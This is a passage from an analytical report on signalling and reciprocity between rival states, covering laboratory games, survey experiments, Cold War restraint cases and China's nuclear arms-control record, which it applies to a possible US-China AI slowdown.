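Sincere players often would not take the larger steps. Even at the best stakes, pairs of sincere players cooperated in the second round only a little over 40% of the time. This rose to 54% when each player had a two in three chance of facing a sincere partner. With a one in three chance, sincere pairs failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time at middling stakes, including those at which Kydd's theory predicts that all sincere pairs would cooperate.

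Much of this caution was a mistake. Sincere players raced in 43.4% of the cases in which holding back had the higher expected payoff, given how other people were playing. In one version, holding back in the first round earned an average of 91 cents, while racing earned 65 cents. Players who raced also learned less from a partner's restraint. They guessed the partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who held back. Practice did not change how people played.

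The players could not talk to each other, so the experiment did not test the announcements that helped in Betz's game. A pledge with a clear explanation might do better. But each player knew the exact odds and saw the partner's move without error, and no government has either advantage in AI policy.

### Misread and mistaken moves

Reciprocity becomes fragile when players make mistakes. Suppose the United States and China are both holding back and both using tit-for-tat, and an American company starts a forbidden training run without telling Washington.

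| Round | Both use tit-for-tat | Both use contrite tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | US races by mistake, China holds back | US races by mistake, China holds back |
| 2 | US holds back, China races | US holds back, China races |
| 3 | US races, China holds back | Both hold back |
| 4 | US holds back, China races | Both hold back |

Under plain tit-for-tat, a mistaken defection starts a cycle of retaliation that continues until another mistake interrupts it, which may leave both sides racing. If errors are random, each player cooperates only half the time in the long run, however rare the errors are.

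Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used computer tournaments, simulations and theory to compare remedies for errors in play. A generous player sometimes lets a defection go unpunished. A contrite player who has defected by mistake accepts the punishment without retaliating, as in the right-hand column above. They found that generosity is highly effective when the other players have not adapted to errors, but that contrition restores cooperation even more quickly when they have.

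If each side forgives a defection with probability *g*, one mistake leads on average to (1 − *g*)/*g* retaliations. Forgiving one time in three gives two retaliations, and forgiving one time in ten gives nine. But a rival who races every time will also go unpunished with probability *g*. A government that fears cheating will therefore prefer to forgive rarely and accept longer disputes.

Contrition gives up less but works only for mistakes that the player knows about. Washington could disclose the forbidden run, stop it and accept a short Chinese suspension of the deal. But if Chinese analysts mistook a data centre running existing models for one training a new model, Washington would believe it had done nothing wrong and would see the suspension as the first breach. Wu and Axelrod modelled errors in carrying out a choice, so their result for contrition doesn't cover this case. Better inspections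 would help, as would a rule requiring each side to ask for an explanation before it retaliates.

### How people read a rival's concessions

Mistakes in interpreting signals are sometimes systematic. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun 2019) reports two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The people most likely to change their minds in response to costly signals were those who needed reassurance least, so the signals drove Americans' views further apart.

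This differs from ordinary disagreement between people who start with different beliefs. In the worked example in the section on signalling theory, a sincere Chinese government was eight times as likely as an insincere one to match the costly step. A match should therefore move an official who began at 60% confidence in China's sincerity to 92%, and one who began at 10% to 47%. The gap between them would shrink from 50 points to 45. But if the second official explained the match away by deciding that an insincere government would match for show 30% of the time, that official would move only to 13%, and the gap would grow to 79 points. Officials could guard against this by recording, before making the offer, how likely they think each type of government is to match it.

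People also seem to believe bad news about a rival more readily than good news. *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, found that respondents treated the mobilisation of a small part of an army as credible evidence of hostility, but did not treat the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. If Chinese officials share this bias, one new round of export controls could outweigh several acts of American restraint. American officials with the same bias would undervalue Chinese restraint.

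People may not reciprocate a gesture even when they find it credible. In April and May 2021, more than 4,500 American adults read about a future Russian leader who closed some of Russia's military bases in the Arctic, and then decided whether the United States should close bases too. In one version, the United States was the stronger power in the Arctic, with nine bases to Russia's seven, and in the other the numbers were reversed.

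| Position of the US in the Arctic | Wanted to reciprocate when Russia closed one base | Wanted to reciprocate when Russia closed most of its bases |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 37% | 45% |
| Weaker | 18% | 44% |

In both versions, after a small closure, people were 31 percentage points more likely to think the leader wanted peace if he had a reputation for preferring diplomacy to force. This reputation also raised support for reciprocating a small closure, by 16 points when the United States was stronger but by less than three points when it was weaker. Many people apparently thought the leader was sincere but still did not want the United States to remain weaker.

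China is behind in frontier AI, so a small American step would put Beijing in much the same position as the weaker side in this survey. If Beijing did not reciprocate, that might reflect the balance of power more than distrust or bad faith. This fits Salib's argument that China will not accept permanent second place, and it suggests that China may not match an American gesture even if the United States makes it more believable.

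### Students, voters and leaders

Yoder and Haynes argue that their main result should hold for leaders, because their undergraduate subjects behaved roughly as the theory predicts and experienced policymakers are presumably at least as rational. They are less sure about the amount of cooperation, which could be higher among leaders. Earlier research found that students and military officers differ in their choices, the information they seek and how they respond to uncertainty. In survey experiments, however, political elites and the public usually respond similarly to a change in the scenario.

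The directions of these effects are more useful than their sizes, and 54% should not be read as the chance that two sincere governments would succeed. Students play for small sums, while leaders can lose office if they fail. Leaders also have intelligence reports and long histories with each other, which could correct a false suspicion or strengthen it.

The three survey projects surveyed only Americans, and none concerned AI, so they are better evidence of how American voters would interpret Chinese restraint than of how Beijing would interpret American restraint. Surveys of the Chinese public could show whether it has the same biases, but the party leadership can ignore public opinion about a foreign offer more freely than an elected government can.

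## Cold War cases of unilateral restraint and how the other side answered

Cold War leaders several times made a concession first and waited to see how their rival would respond. The stakes were far higher than in laboratory experiments with students, and historians can now compare some of the responses with what the rival was doing in private. The rival usually responded in kind, sometimes within days. The worst failure came when the Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons while secretly expanding its own programme. Outsiders learned the programme's true size only after scientists began to defect in 1989.

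| First move | Reply | Time to reply | Could outsiders check the reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union agrees to leave Austria, 1955 | Western troops leave too, and leaders meet in Geneva | Two months to the meeting | Yes |
| Soviet Union offers to stop nuclear tests if the US and Britain do, 1958 | Both stop | Seven months | Mostly, but small underground tests were hard to detect |
| US forgoes atmospheric tests, June 1963 | Soviet Union halts bomber production, then signs a test ban | Five days, then eight weeks | Yes, for atmospheric tests |
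| US gives up biological weapons, 1969 | Soviet Union signs a ban and secretly expands its programme | Over two years | No |
| Soviet Union stops all nuclear tests, 1985 | US keeps testing | No match | Yes |
| Soviet Union announces troop cuts, December 1988 | US proposes lower troop ceilings | Almost six months | Yes |
| US withdraws short-range nuclear weapons, September 1991 | Soviet Union does much the same | Eight days | Only in part |

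### Austria, 1955

The Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and France occupied Austria after the Second World War. In April 1953, weeks after Stalin's death, President Dwight Eisenhower said he wanted deeds from Moscow, and named an Austrian treaty as one that would show sincerity. In this case, the invitation came from the United States, which was waiting to be convinced.

Stalin's successors took it up two years later. They insisted on Austrian neutrality in talks with the Austrian government in April 1955, according to Austria in USA's *The U.S. and the Making of the Austrian State Treaty (1946–1955)*. The four powers signed the treaty on 15 May, and their troops had left by late October.

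Bischof (1992), in *The Anglo-American Powers and Austrian Neutrality, 1953–1955*, calls this the first substantial Soviet concession to the West in Europe since the war, and one that carried considerable risks for Moscow's position in Eastern Europe. But the Soviet Union was giving up something of declining value. The Los Angeles Times' *When the Soviets Want Yes* points out that Communists had no chance of taking power in Austria. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev badly wanted to meet Eisenhower, and the American secretary of state had made the treaty a precondition for the meeting, which took place in Geneva in July.

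Deborah Larson's *Crisis prevention and the Austrian State Treaty* (1987) draws on Osgood's GRIT and the laboratory work on it. The case fits the theory in one respect, because smaller Soviet gestures in 1953 had not won a summit, but a visible withdrawal from Austria that would have been hard to reverse did. Eisenhower remained suspicious and told his advisers that Germany was the "real target", presumably because a neutral Austria might tempt West Germans to leave the Western alliance. Mueller's *A Good Example of Peaceful Coexistence* shows that the Kremlin did present Austria as an example of what a Western state could gain from neutrality.

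The United States was right to believe the Soviet promise about Austria, since the troops left and stayed out. But the withdrawal was poor evidence of how Moscow would act elsewhere, and Soviet tanks crushed an uprising in neighbouring Hungary the next year.

### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1963

The best Cold War example of a conditional pledge is the nuclear test moratorium of 1958. As CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) recounts, the Soviet Union said on 31 March that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same while they negotiated a treaty. The moratorium began seven months later, after many hurried tests, and lasted nearly three years.

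No inspectors checked whether the two sides were keeping to the moratorium on nuclear testing. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, part of the State Department's record of American foreign policy, mentions American concern that the Soviets were testing in secret. Khrushchev maintained that the controls Washington wanted would endanger Soviet security. On 30 August 1961, Moscow announced that it was resuming nuclear tests.

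Soviet scientists had prepared the new tests while the talks were under way. The United States resumed underground tests in about two weeks, but didn't test in the atmosphere until April 1962. A government that keeps its promise in good faith may let its teams and equipment run down, and notice the loss of readiness only when the other side quits. This risk is easy to overlook when designing a pledge. An American AI pledge would carry a similar risk if companies broke up the teams and released the computing power they would need to resume.

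Less than two years later, on 10 June 1963, President John F. Kennedy tried an opening step. In a speech at American University, he said both alliances had a deep interest in halting the arms race. The Office of the Historian's *328. Editorial Note* records that he also announced talks in Moscow on a test ban. He promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere so long as other states did not.

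*The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), by the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, traces the Soviet replies to Kennedy's speech. Soviet newspapers printed it in full, and the Soviet government let a broadcast of it through without jamming. The day after the speech, Moscow dropped its objection to sending United Nations observers to Yemen, and Washington then stopped opposing full status for Hungary's delegation at the United Nations. On 15 June Khrushchev announced a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The two governments agreed on a hotline five days later and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water on 5 August.

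Neither side gave up much with its first step. Etzioni noted that American scientists still had a year or more of results from the 1962 tests to analyse, and that the Soviet Union was probably about to phase out its bombers. By the standard of the signalling models, an insincere government could easily have made the same gestures. They were useful because they led quickly to a treaty, and both sides could verify compliance with it from a distance.

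The timing suggests Kennedy's speech had some effect. Soviet propaganda about disarmament hardened between March and May 1963, softened from June to October and then hardened again. But Khrushchev had agreed to the Moscow talks before Kennedy announced them, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the previous autumn. The speech probably sped up a thaw that had already begun.

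Neither country tested in the atmosphere again, so Kennedy was right if he concluded that the Soviet commitment to the ban was real. But neither country's conduct showed a wish to end the arms race. An article in The New York Review of Books argues that testing and development moved underground, where weapons scientists perfected missiles with several warheads and defences against missiles. A limit on the size of AI training runs could have the same result if companies moved their effort to methods that the limit did not cover.

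### Gorbachev's offers, 1985 to 1988

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to join him. He extended the halt several times and ended it in February 1987, after the United States had carried out more than twenty tests. The halt was a real sacrifice but a smaller one than it looked, because the Soviets, according to the Reagan administration, had just finished an accelerated round of testing. All three test halts followed a burst of tests. An AI company could similarly announce a pause just after it finished training a model.

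The administration dismissed the offer as propaganda. Time reported that the administration's attitude began to change after 5 December 1985, when Gorbachev wrote to President Ronald Reagan that American inspectors would be welcome if the United States stopped testing too. Moscow had refused inspections of sensitive sites for 25 years. In the summer of 1986 it also let seismologists from a private American group install instruments near its main test site.

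American officials still refused. A State Department spokesman explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* that a moratorium was "not in our security interests". Better inspections could not have met this objection, because the United States wanted to keep testing whatever the Soviets did. FBIS (1986), a government service that analysed foreign broadcasts, judged in August that Gorbachev's latest extension was aimed mainly at Reagan's critics in the United States and Western Europe.

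Gorbachev complained about such readings. In January 1986, he had also proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by the end of the century. According to documents published by the National Security Archive, a Washington research group, he asked visiting American congressmen that April why the United States didn't "test his intentions" by accepting. Reagan's diary shows that he first reacted positively to the January plan, and he started a serious study of it. Moscow therefore learned little about the president's own views from the public refusals.

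The American refusal to stop testing was not proof of bad faith, since the United States was quite willing to give up its intermediate-range missiles. In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated all American and Soviet land-based missiles of that range. The National Security Archive (2019) found that most of the proposals for even more intrusive inspections came from the Soviet side. A Chinese refusal to limit training runs would be similarly weak evidence about whether Beijing would accept, for example, limits on AI in nuclear command.

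Gorbachev gave up much more on 7 December 1988, when he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 within two years, without waiting for the West. He also said it would withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, which NATO could observe. These moves reduced the Soviet Union's ability to launch a surprise attack, which an aggressive Soviet government would have wanted to keep.

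President George H. W. Bush took office the next month and ordered a long policy review. In May 1989 he proposed that each superpower keep no more than 275,000 troops in Europe, and a treaty cutting conventional forces followed in 1990. Kydd used the end of the Cold War to illustrate his model of reassurance, and Gorbachev's troop cuts fit it well. They were correctly read as a sign that the Soviet threat in Europe was shrinking. But the Soviet economy was in trouble by then, so it is hard to separate Gorbachev's good intentions from his need to save money.

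### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its land-based short-range nuclear weapons and remove similar weapons from its ships. He also took bombers and some missiles off alert. Koch explains in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992* that Bush made almost none of this conditional. Only his proposals for talks and for a formal treaty, later START II, required a Soviet partner. Close allies and the Soviet leadership learned of the plan only hours before he announced it.

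Gorbachev replied on 5 October with a similar list and a one-year halt to nuclear testing. Russia Matters presents this exchange, like Kennedy's, as a success for GRIT. The exchange covered thousands of weapons in eight days, which no formal negotiation could have done.

The American military had little remaining use for many of the weapons that Bush gave up. The Soviet Union was also breaking up, and both governments feared that small, portable nuclear weapons would be left scattered across its republics. The Soviet reply was therefore better evidence of this shared fear than of goodwill, though the fear was enough to get the weapons moved.

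The initiatives included no inspections. American officials later complained that Russia had not carried out all its promises, but had no agreed way to settle the matter. Within three months of the exchange, the Soviet leadership and then the Soviet state were gone, so even a correct reading of Gorbachev's intentions would soon have been out of date.

### Biological weapons, 1969 to 1992

Of these steps, the American decision to give up biological weapons looked most like a complete success. President Richard Nixon ended the offensive programme on 25 November 1969. Over the next three years the United States destroyed its stockpile in front of American and foreign reporters and began converting its facilities to civilian use. It gave up little by doing so, because it had thousands of nuclear weapons and little need of biological weapons to deter an attack.

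Britain had proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons worldwide. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Moscow first opposed the idea but changed its position in 1971. American and Soviet negotiators then removed the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site verification. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972.

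At the end of 1971, months before the signing, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme. The programme grew to 40 to 50 facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. It included at least seven or eight plants ready to make thousands of tons of agents within a year of being ordered to. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* notes that the programme's full scale became known only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

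This match was misleading because an insincere government risked almost nothing by signing. The treaty provided for no inspections, and a state with a complaint could only take it to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. The Americans could show that they had destroyed a stockpile, but neither side could easily show that it had no hidden laboratory. There was at least one strong warning, in 1979, when anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Washington suspected a leak from a military site, Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and without inspections the dispute continued for over a decade.

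Soviet distrust may have contributed to the decision. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) argues that the Soviets did not believe Nixon. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation toured former American weapons buildings, and its leader complained that the visit was superficial. The security service also told Soviet weapons scientists that the United States was secretly continuing its programme.

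American agencies had helped to create this suspicion. Since 1965 the FBI and the US Army had fed Moscow false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the offensive programme was continuing in secret. The White House and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Leitenberg says that later Soviet documents never mention the deception, so nobody knows whether it influenced the decision. But the United States had secretly contradicted its own honest public signal. If Washington announced an AI slowdown, Beijing could reasonably worry about a similar contradiction, with an American agency continuing the work in secret.

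Distrust does not fully explain the Soviet biological weapons programme, which kept growing even though Soviet intelligence never located an American one in the two decades after 1971. Zilinskas attributes much of this growth to Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who wanted money for genetic engineering. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that officials would fund no medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The military leadership also believed that the Soviet Union was behind in the wider arms race. A government can thus cheat on a treaty because part of it benefits from cheating, even if the diplomats who sign the treaty intend to comply.

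American and British officials pressed the Soviets to close their biological weapons programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Politburo documents show that Gorbachev knew about the programme, yet he repeatedly denied that it existed. Leitenberg points out that this was Gorbachev's weakest period politically and that the military was lying to him too. Still, he was openly cutting troops and nuclear missiles at the same time, so he kept promises that other governments could check while breaking one that they could not.

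The American step failed as a test of intentions but limited the loss fairly well. The United States had given up weapons that it thought it could spare. Soviet systems for delivering biological weapons could not reach the continental United States outside Alaska, though NATO forces and civilians in Europe were more exposed.

Large AI data centres, like the tank divisions, would be difficult to hide because of their size and heavy electricity use. The computation inside them, like the work in the laboratories, is much harder to observe, and a civilian company can train a forbidden model on the same machines that serve ordinary customers.

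### Counting every exchange

A list of famous cases is a biased sample because people are more likely to remember steps that led to treaties than speeches that led nowhere. One remedy is to count all reported dealings between rival states each month and test whether cooperation by one side tends to follow cooperation by the other.

Goldstein and Freeman, in *Three-Way Street* (1990), did this for the United States, the Soviet Union and China over about forty years. They used event data, in which coders score each reported act, such as a threat, a visit or a treaty, on a scale from hostile to friendly. They then used vector autoregression, a statistical method that predicts each country's behaviour from its own past behaviour and that of the others. In a simplified version with two countries and one month's delay, Soviet friendliness towards the United States in month *t* is

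*S*(*t*) = *a* + *b* × *S*(*t* − 1) + *c* × *U*(*t* − 1) + error,

where *U* is American friendliness towards the Soviet Union. The number *b* measures habit and *c* measures reciprocity. If *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.2, a single American gesture worth 10 points raises Soviet friendliness by 2 points the next month, 1 point the month after, and 4 points in total. A model with three countries can also show whether Moscow reacted to dealings between Washington and Beijing.

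Goldstein and Freeman concluded that the three powers did reciprocate, contrary to critics who doubted that countries behave this way. They described Gorbachev's approach as a "super-version" of GRIT, because he kept making concessions even when the replies were slow. A later study, *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97*, applied the same method to 12 pairs of states and found reciprocity in nearly all the pairs with sustained conflicts, which suggests that reciprocity isn't limited to the superpowers.

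The method is limited because newspapers report only a small and unrepresentative share of what governments do, and because standard versions of the statistics suit continuous measurements better than counts of events. Countries that reciprocate cooperation also tend to reciprocate hostility, so a new export control could prompt a response as readily as a pause could.

Event data also contain only what reporters could see. Coders working from the news in 1972 would have scored the Soviet signature on the biological weapons ban as a friendly act and missed the secret expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme. High measured reciprocity is good evidence that a visible American step will tend to improve China's visible behaviour, but it cannot show whether China's government is sincere.

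### How similar the AI race is

The country that moved first in these cases usually risked little if the other side didn't reciprocate. By 1963 the United States was well ahead in nuclear weapons, but each side could already do the other terrible damage, and a few months without atmospheric tests would not have changed that. By the 1980s the two arsenals were roughly equal, and further additions mattered even less. Nobody has shown that AI has a similar point beyond which further gains matter little. If better models help companies build their successors faster, a delay of a few months could set back the side that pauses more than a halt in nuclear testing did.

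Gorbachev could also offer equal cuts because the two sides had comparable forces, whereas China is behind in AI.

Historians still disagree about what produced the successes. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, notes that Bush credited the American military build-up for the agreements of the late 1980s, while Gorbachev and other former Soviet leaders denied that it had intimidated them. Wittner stresses the pressure of the anti-nuclear movement. In Austria, Khrushchev's victory over his hardline foreign minister mattered, and Bischof reports that American historians gave much of the credit to the direct talks between Vienna and Moscow. An opening step may work mostly when the rival already has its own reasons to change course. It could still be worth taking, because an outsider often cannot tell when the rival is ready to change, and Eisenhower had to wait two years for his answer.

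## China's record in nuclear arms control talks

China has mostly refused to discuss limits on its nuclear weapons, on the grounds that the United States and Russia have far more of them. The refusals alone are weak evidence of what China wants, because a government would refuse whether it objected to unequal limits or was buying time to build up. Better evidence comes from what China did after the superpowers made the cuts it had asked for, and from the limits it did accept.

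### The refusals of 2019 and 2020

In 2019 the Trump administration began pressing China to join an arms control treaty with the United States and Russia. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and was due to expire in February 2021.

China refused to join nuclear arms control talks with the United States and Russia in 2019 and again in July 2020. CNN's *China says it won't join nuclear talks until the US reduces its* (2020) gave an estimate of about 320 Chinese warheads, against at least 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. Fu Cong, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, said that China would gladly join the day after the United States agreed to come down to China's level, but added, "But actually, we know that's not going to happen." CNN (2020) reported the next day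 that the State Department had welcomed this as a "commitment to engage" and that the Chinese embassy had answered that Beijing had "no interest". Fu also called the American invitation a ploy to create a pretext for leaving New START, according to China Daily (2020).

The invitation was a poor test of China's intentions. *China's Stance on Nuclear Arms Control and New START*, published by the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, reports testimony to Congress by the group's chairman, Thomas Countryman. He said that applying New START's limits to China would either endorse a fivefold increase in Chinese weapons or require the United States and Russia to cut down to China's level. A treaty that froze all three arsenals would have made China's inferiority permanent, so even a Chinese government that wanted fewer nuclear weapons in the world had reason to refuse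 it.

Fu's counter-offer was no better as a test of the United States. A government gives up nothing by making an offer that the other side is certain to reject, and Fu himself predicted the rejection.

### From suspended talks to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023. In July 2024 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, announced that China was postponing another round because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan (Liang 2024, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*). Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, suspects that the disappointing results of earlier talks also played a part. If Taiwan was the main reason, the suspension showed how strongly Beijing objected to the arms sales but is very little evidence of whether it would limit its arsenal. China could likewise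 break off AI talks over an unrelated dispute.

In November 2025 China published its first white paper on arms control in 20 years. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) found that the white paper reaffirmed China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first but gave only a limited explanation of the country's large build-up. Table.Media's *Arms control* (2025) reported that it contained no commitment to restrict any particular weapon. In *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, Rust (2025) thought greater openness about the arsenal had never been likely.

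After returning to office, Trump called several times in 2025 for nuclear talks with both Russia and China. That August, the Chinese foreign ministry called the idea neither reasonable nor realistic. New START, which the Biden administration had extended by five years, expired in February 2026, leaving Washington and Moscow with no binding limits. *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (Averre, 2026) reports that Trump promised "a better agreement" and wanted China in it.

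China gave the same official answer in October 2026. Mao Ning, another foreign ministry spokesperson, said that China's forces were nowhere near the scale of America's or Russia's and that asking China to join disarmament talks at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and impossible, according to a Chinese news site (Meng, 2026).

SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks nuclear arsenals, publishes the most widely used estimates. Its *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts the military stockpiles of all nine nuclear-armed states at about 9,745 warheads in total in January 2026. The United States and Russia each had around 3,700 to 4,400 of these, according to SIPRI figures in The News. The 2020 figures of 5,000 or more also counted retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. SIPRI's estimate for China was about 600 in January 2025. The American stockpile is about six times the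 size of China's, so Mao's description was roughly fair.

Less than five weeks after Mao called disarmament talks impossible, Xi Jinping hosted Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. Their joint declaration of 19 November, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints in full, promises a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but sets no limits on any country's arsenal. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it would negotiate. The omission could reflect a real change in China's position, or Xi may have left the demand out as a courtesy to his guests.

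That morning Trump had told Fox News that when he asked the Chinese to stop building nuclear weapons, they agreed but asked whether the United States would cut 2,000 of its own. After the summit he told Reuters that a country with 4,000 nuclear weapons would find it very hard to offer up half of them, as The Straits Times' *Trump says after talks with Xi and Putin a deal limiting nuclear* (2026) reports. If Trump described the exchange accurately, China had made a conditional pledge with a specific number and he had declined it. Beijing would have learned that Trump disliked that deal, but not whether he would accept a different one.

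### The 1982 condition

China had asked for a 50 percent cut before. On 11 June 1982, its foreign minister, Huang Hua, told a UN General Assembly special session on disarmament that the session was "a place to test the good faith of each Government" (United Nations, *8th Plenary Meeting*, 1982).

Huang's condition was that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, improving and manufacturing nuclear weapons and cut all types of their nuclear weapons and delivery systems by 50%. China would then be ready to join the other nuclear states in ending development and production and in reducing their arsenals further. Beijing Review (1982), an official magazine, printed the offer ten days later, so Beijing clearly wanted it noticed. *Von Maximalforderungen zum Gradualismus* (Weggel, 1982) described the offer as a move from maximal demands to gradual steps.

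The American stockpile fell from about 23,000 warheads in 1982 to about 11,000 in 1994 and under 5,000 in 2012, and the Soviet and then Russian stockpile also shrank by well over half. China did not join the reductions, and it changed its terms for joining them.

| Date | What China wanted first | What China would then do |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | The superpowers halve their arsenals and stop testing, improving and making nuclear weapons | Stop developing and producing nuclear weapons, then join further cuts |
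| 2012 | "Drastic reductions" by the US and Russia | Join talks with the other nuclear states "when conditions are ripe" |
| July 2020 | The US comes down to China's level | Join three-way talks |
| November 2026, according to Trump | The US cuts 2,000 weapons | Stop building more |

The 2012 wording comes from a Chinese diplomat quoted in The Moscow Times (2012). By then China had dropped the 50% figure, and in 2020 it was asking for parity. It was also offering less in return, going from a 1982 promise to stop producing weapons to a 2020 promise only to attend talks.

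In China's defence, the superpowers never met the whole condition. They stopped testing in the early 1990s but went on improving their missiles and warheads. Huang had also said more broadly that the superpowers should cut "substantially" and the others should follow in reasonable proportion. China can fairly claim to have kept to that principle. SIPRI (2010) found that China's declared principles on nuclear arms control had changed little since the 1960s.

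China kept the same principle but changed the threshold once the superpowers had passed it. The same could happen with a Chinese condition on AI. If Beijing said that it would slow down once the United States had done so "substantially", Washington could slow down and then find that it had not done enough. A condition with a number, a date and a stated Chinese response would be harder to revise, although China did revise its 1982 condition, which had a number and a stated response.

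### The limits that China accepted

On the day of its first nuclear test, in October 1964, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It has since urged the other nuclear powers to promise the same. It gave the other four recognised nuclear states a draft no-first-use treaty in 1994 and proposed the idea again in July 2024, the same month it suspended arms control talks with Washington.

Chinese officials have treated a promise of no first use as a test of other governments. *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, a volume by Chinese experts, quotes one official who said that no first use was "not a difficult thing to do" and that whether the superpowers could accept it was "a strict test of their genuine desire for disarmament".

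The no-first-use proposal was a poor test, because the promise constrains China much less than the United States. A force of a few hundred warheads could not destroy the American arsenal in a surprise attack, so China gives up little by ruling one out. The United States has long kept the option of using nuclear weapons first to protect its allies from a conventional attack, so an American government could sincerely want fewer nuclear weapons and still refuse to make the promise. No one can verify a promise about what a leader will do in a crisis, either. In 2021 Sha Zukang, a former Chinese disarmament ambassador, suggested that the unconditional promise "may not apply to the US", as the South China Morning Post reported in *China should 'fine-tune' nuclear weapons policy amid US pressure, ex-diplomat says*, but official policy did not change.

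The ban on nuclear testing disadvantaged China more than the United States. China had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000, so an equal ban left American scientists with far more data for designing warheads. China nevertheless began a moratorium on 30 July 1996, the day after its last acknowledged test, and signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty that September. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019), a University of Maryland study, examines the treaty's effect on China's nuclear capabilities.

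But China timed its testing halt to follow a burst of tests. It had tested seven times since October 1993, while the United States and Russia were observing moratoriums. Like the three Cold War test halts, which also followed bursts of testing, China's halt was a smaller sacrifice than it looked.

International pressure seems to have mattered too. In an interview published by the Wilson Center (2016), Sha said that China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1990s, despite strong reservations, "because the trend was very clear." China may be more likely to accept a limit on AI once most other countries have accepted it and staying out has become embarrassing.

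Neither China nor the United States has ratified the nuclear test ban treaty, and the United States now accuses China of breaking it. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) describes a US allegation that China set off a ten-ton nuclear explosion in June 2020, which would be far smaller than an ordinary nuclear test. In October 2026 a senior US official argued that the treaty's monitoring system could not verify a complete ban.

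If the allegation is true, China cheated only on the part of the ban that others could not easily check, much as the Soviet Union cheated in its hidden weapons programmes but not in its visible ones. Visits by China and the United States to each other's test sites could help settle whether the allegation is true. CNN reported that the Trump administration had discussed such visits and that China had proposed visits to weapons laboratories, but Chinese officials denied making that proposal.

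### Principle or delay

China's official reason for staying out of talks is that arms limits can preserve stronger countries' advantage. A Chinese government statement reproduced by the Nautilus Institute opposes countries that use arms control "as a tool to weaken other countries" and reinforce their own superiority. Huang made a similar point in 1982, saying that the side that gains the upper hand in an arms race wants to freeze it, while the side that is behind wants to catch up. He was describing the superpowers, but his point about the side that is behind applies equally well to China.

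That year, the CIA's *China at the UN* took a less generous view, observing that staying out of the talks served China well because it could criticise the superpowers' arsenals while continuing to develop its own.

| Situation | Prediction if China objects to unequal limits | Prediction if China is buying time | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is far behind | Refuses limits on numbers | Refuses limits on numbers | It refused |
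| The larger powers cut | Keeps to its stated terms | Finds new terms | The terms changed |
| An equal rule would cost China more | Accepts it if others do | Accepts it after getting what it needs | It accepted the test ban after a final series of tests |
| China can afford more weapons | Builds enough to survive an attack | Builds towards its rivals' numbers | Slow growth for decades, then fast growth |
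| The gap narrows | Becomes readier to negotiate | Raises its price | Too early to judge |

Under both explanations, China would refuse while it was far behind, so its refusals from 2019 to 2026 do little to distinguish them. The size of its arsenal is more informative. SIPRI estimated that China had only about 240 warheads in 2012, thirty years after Huang's speech and after decades of rapid economic growth. If the government had wanted time to catch up, it would probably have built many more by then.

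SIPRI's estimate of China's arsenal has since risen, from about 320 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025. By the end of 2021, less than a year and a half after Fu's remarks, American researchers using satellite images had found that China was building roughly 300 missile silos. It is hard to believe that officials planning this expansion wanted a treaty that would have prevented it.

China may still have been acting out of distrust rather than ambition. A small arsenal deters an attack only if some of it would survive a first strike and get past missile defences. Both Beijing and Moscow have condemned Golden Dome, Trump's proposed missile defence system, as a threat to strategic stability. A government that feared losing its deterrent might build up its arsenal and sincerely want limits later.

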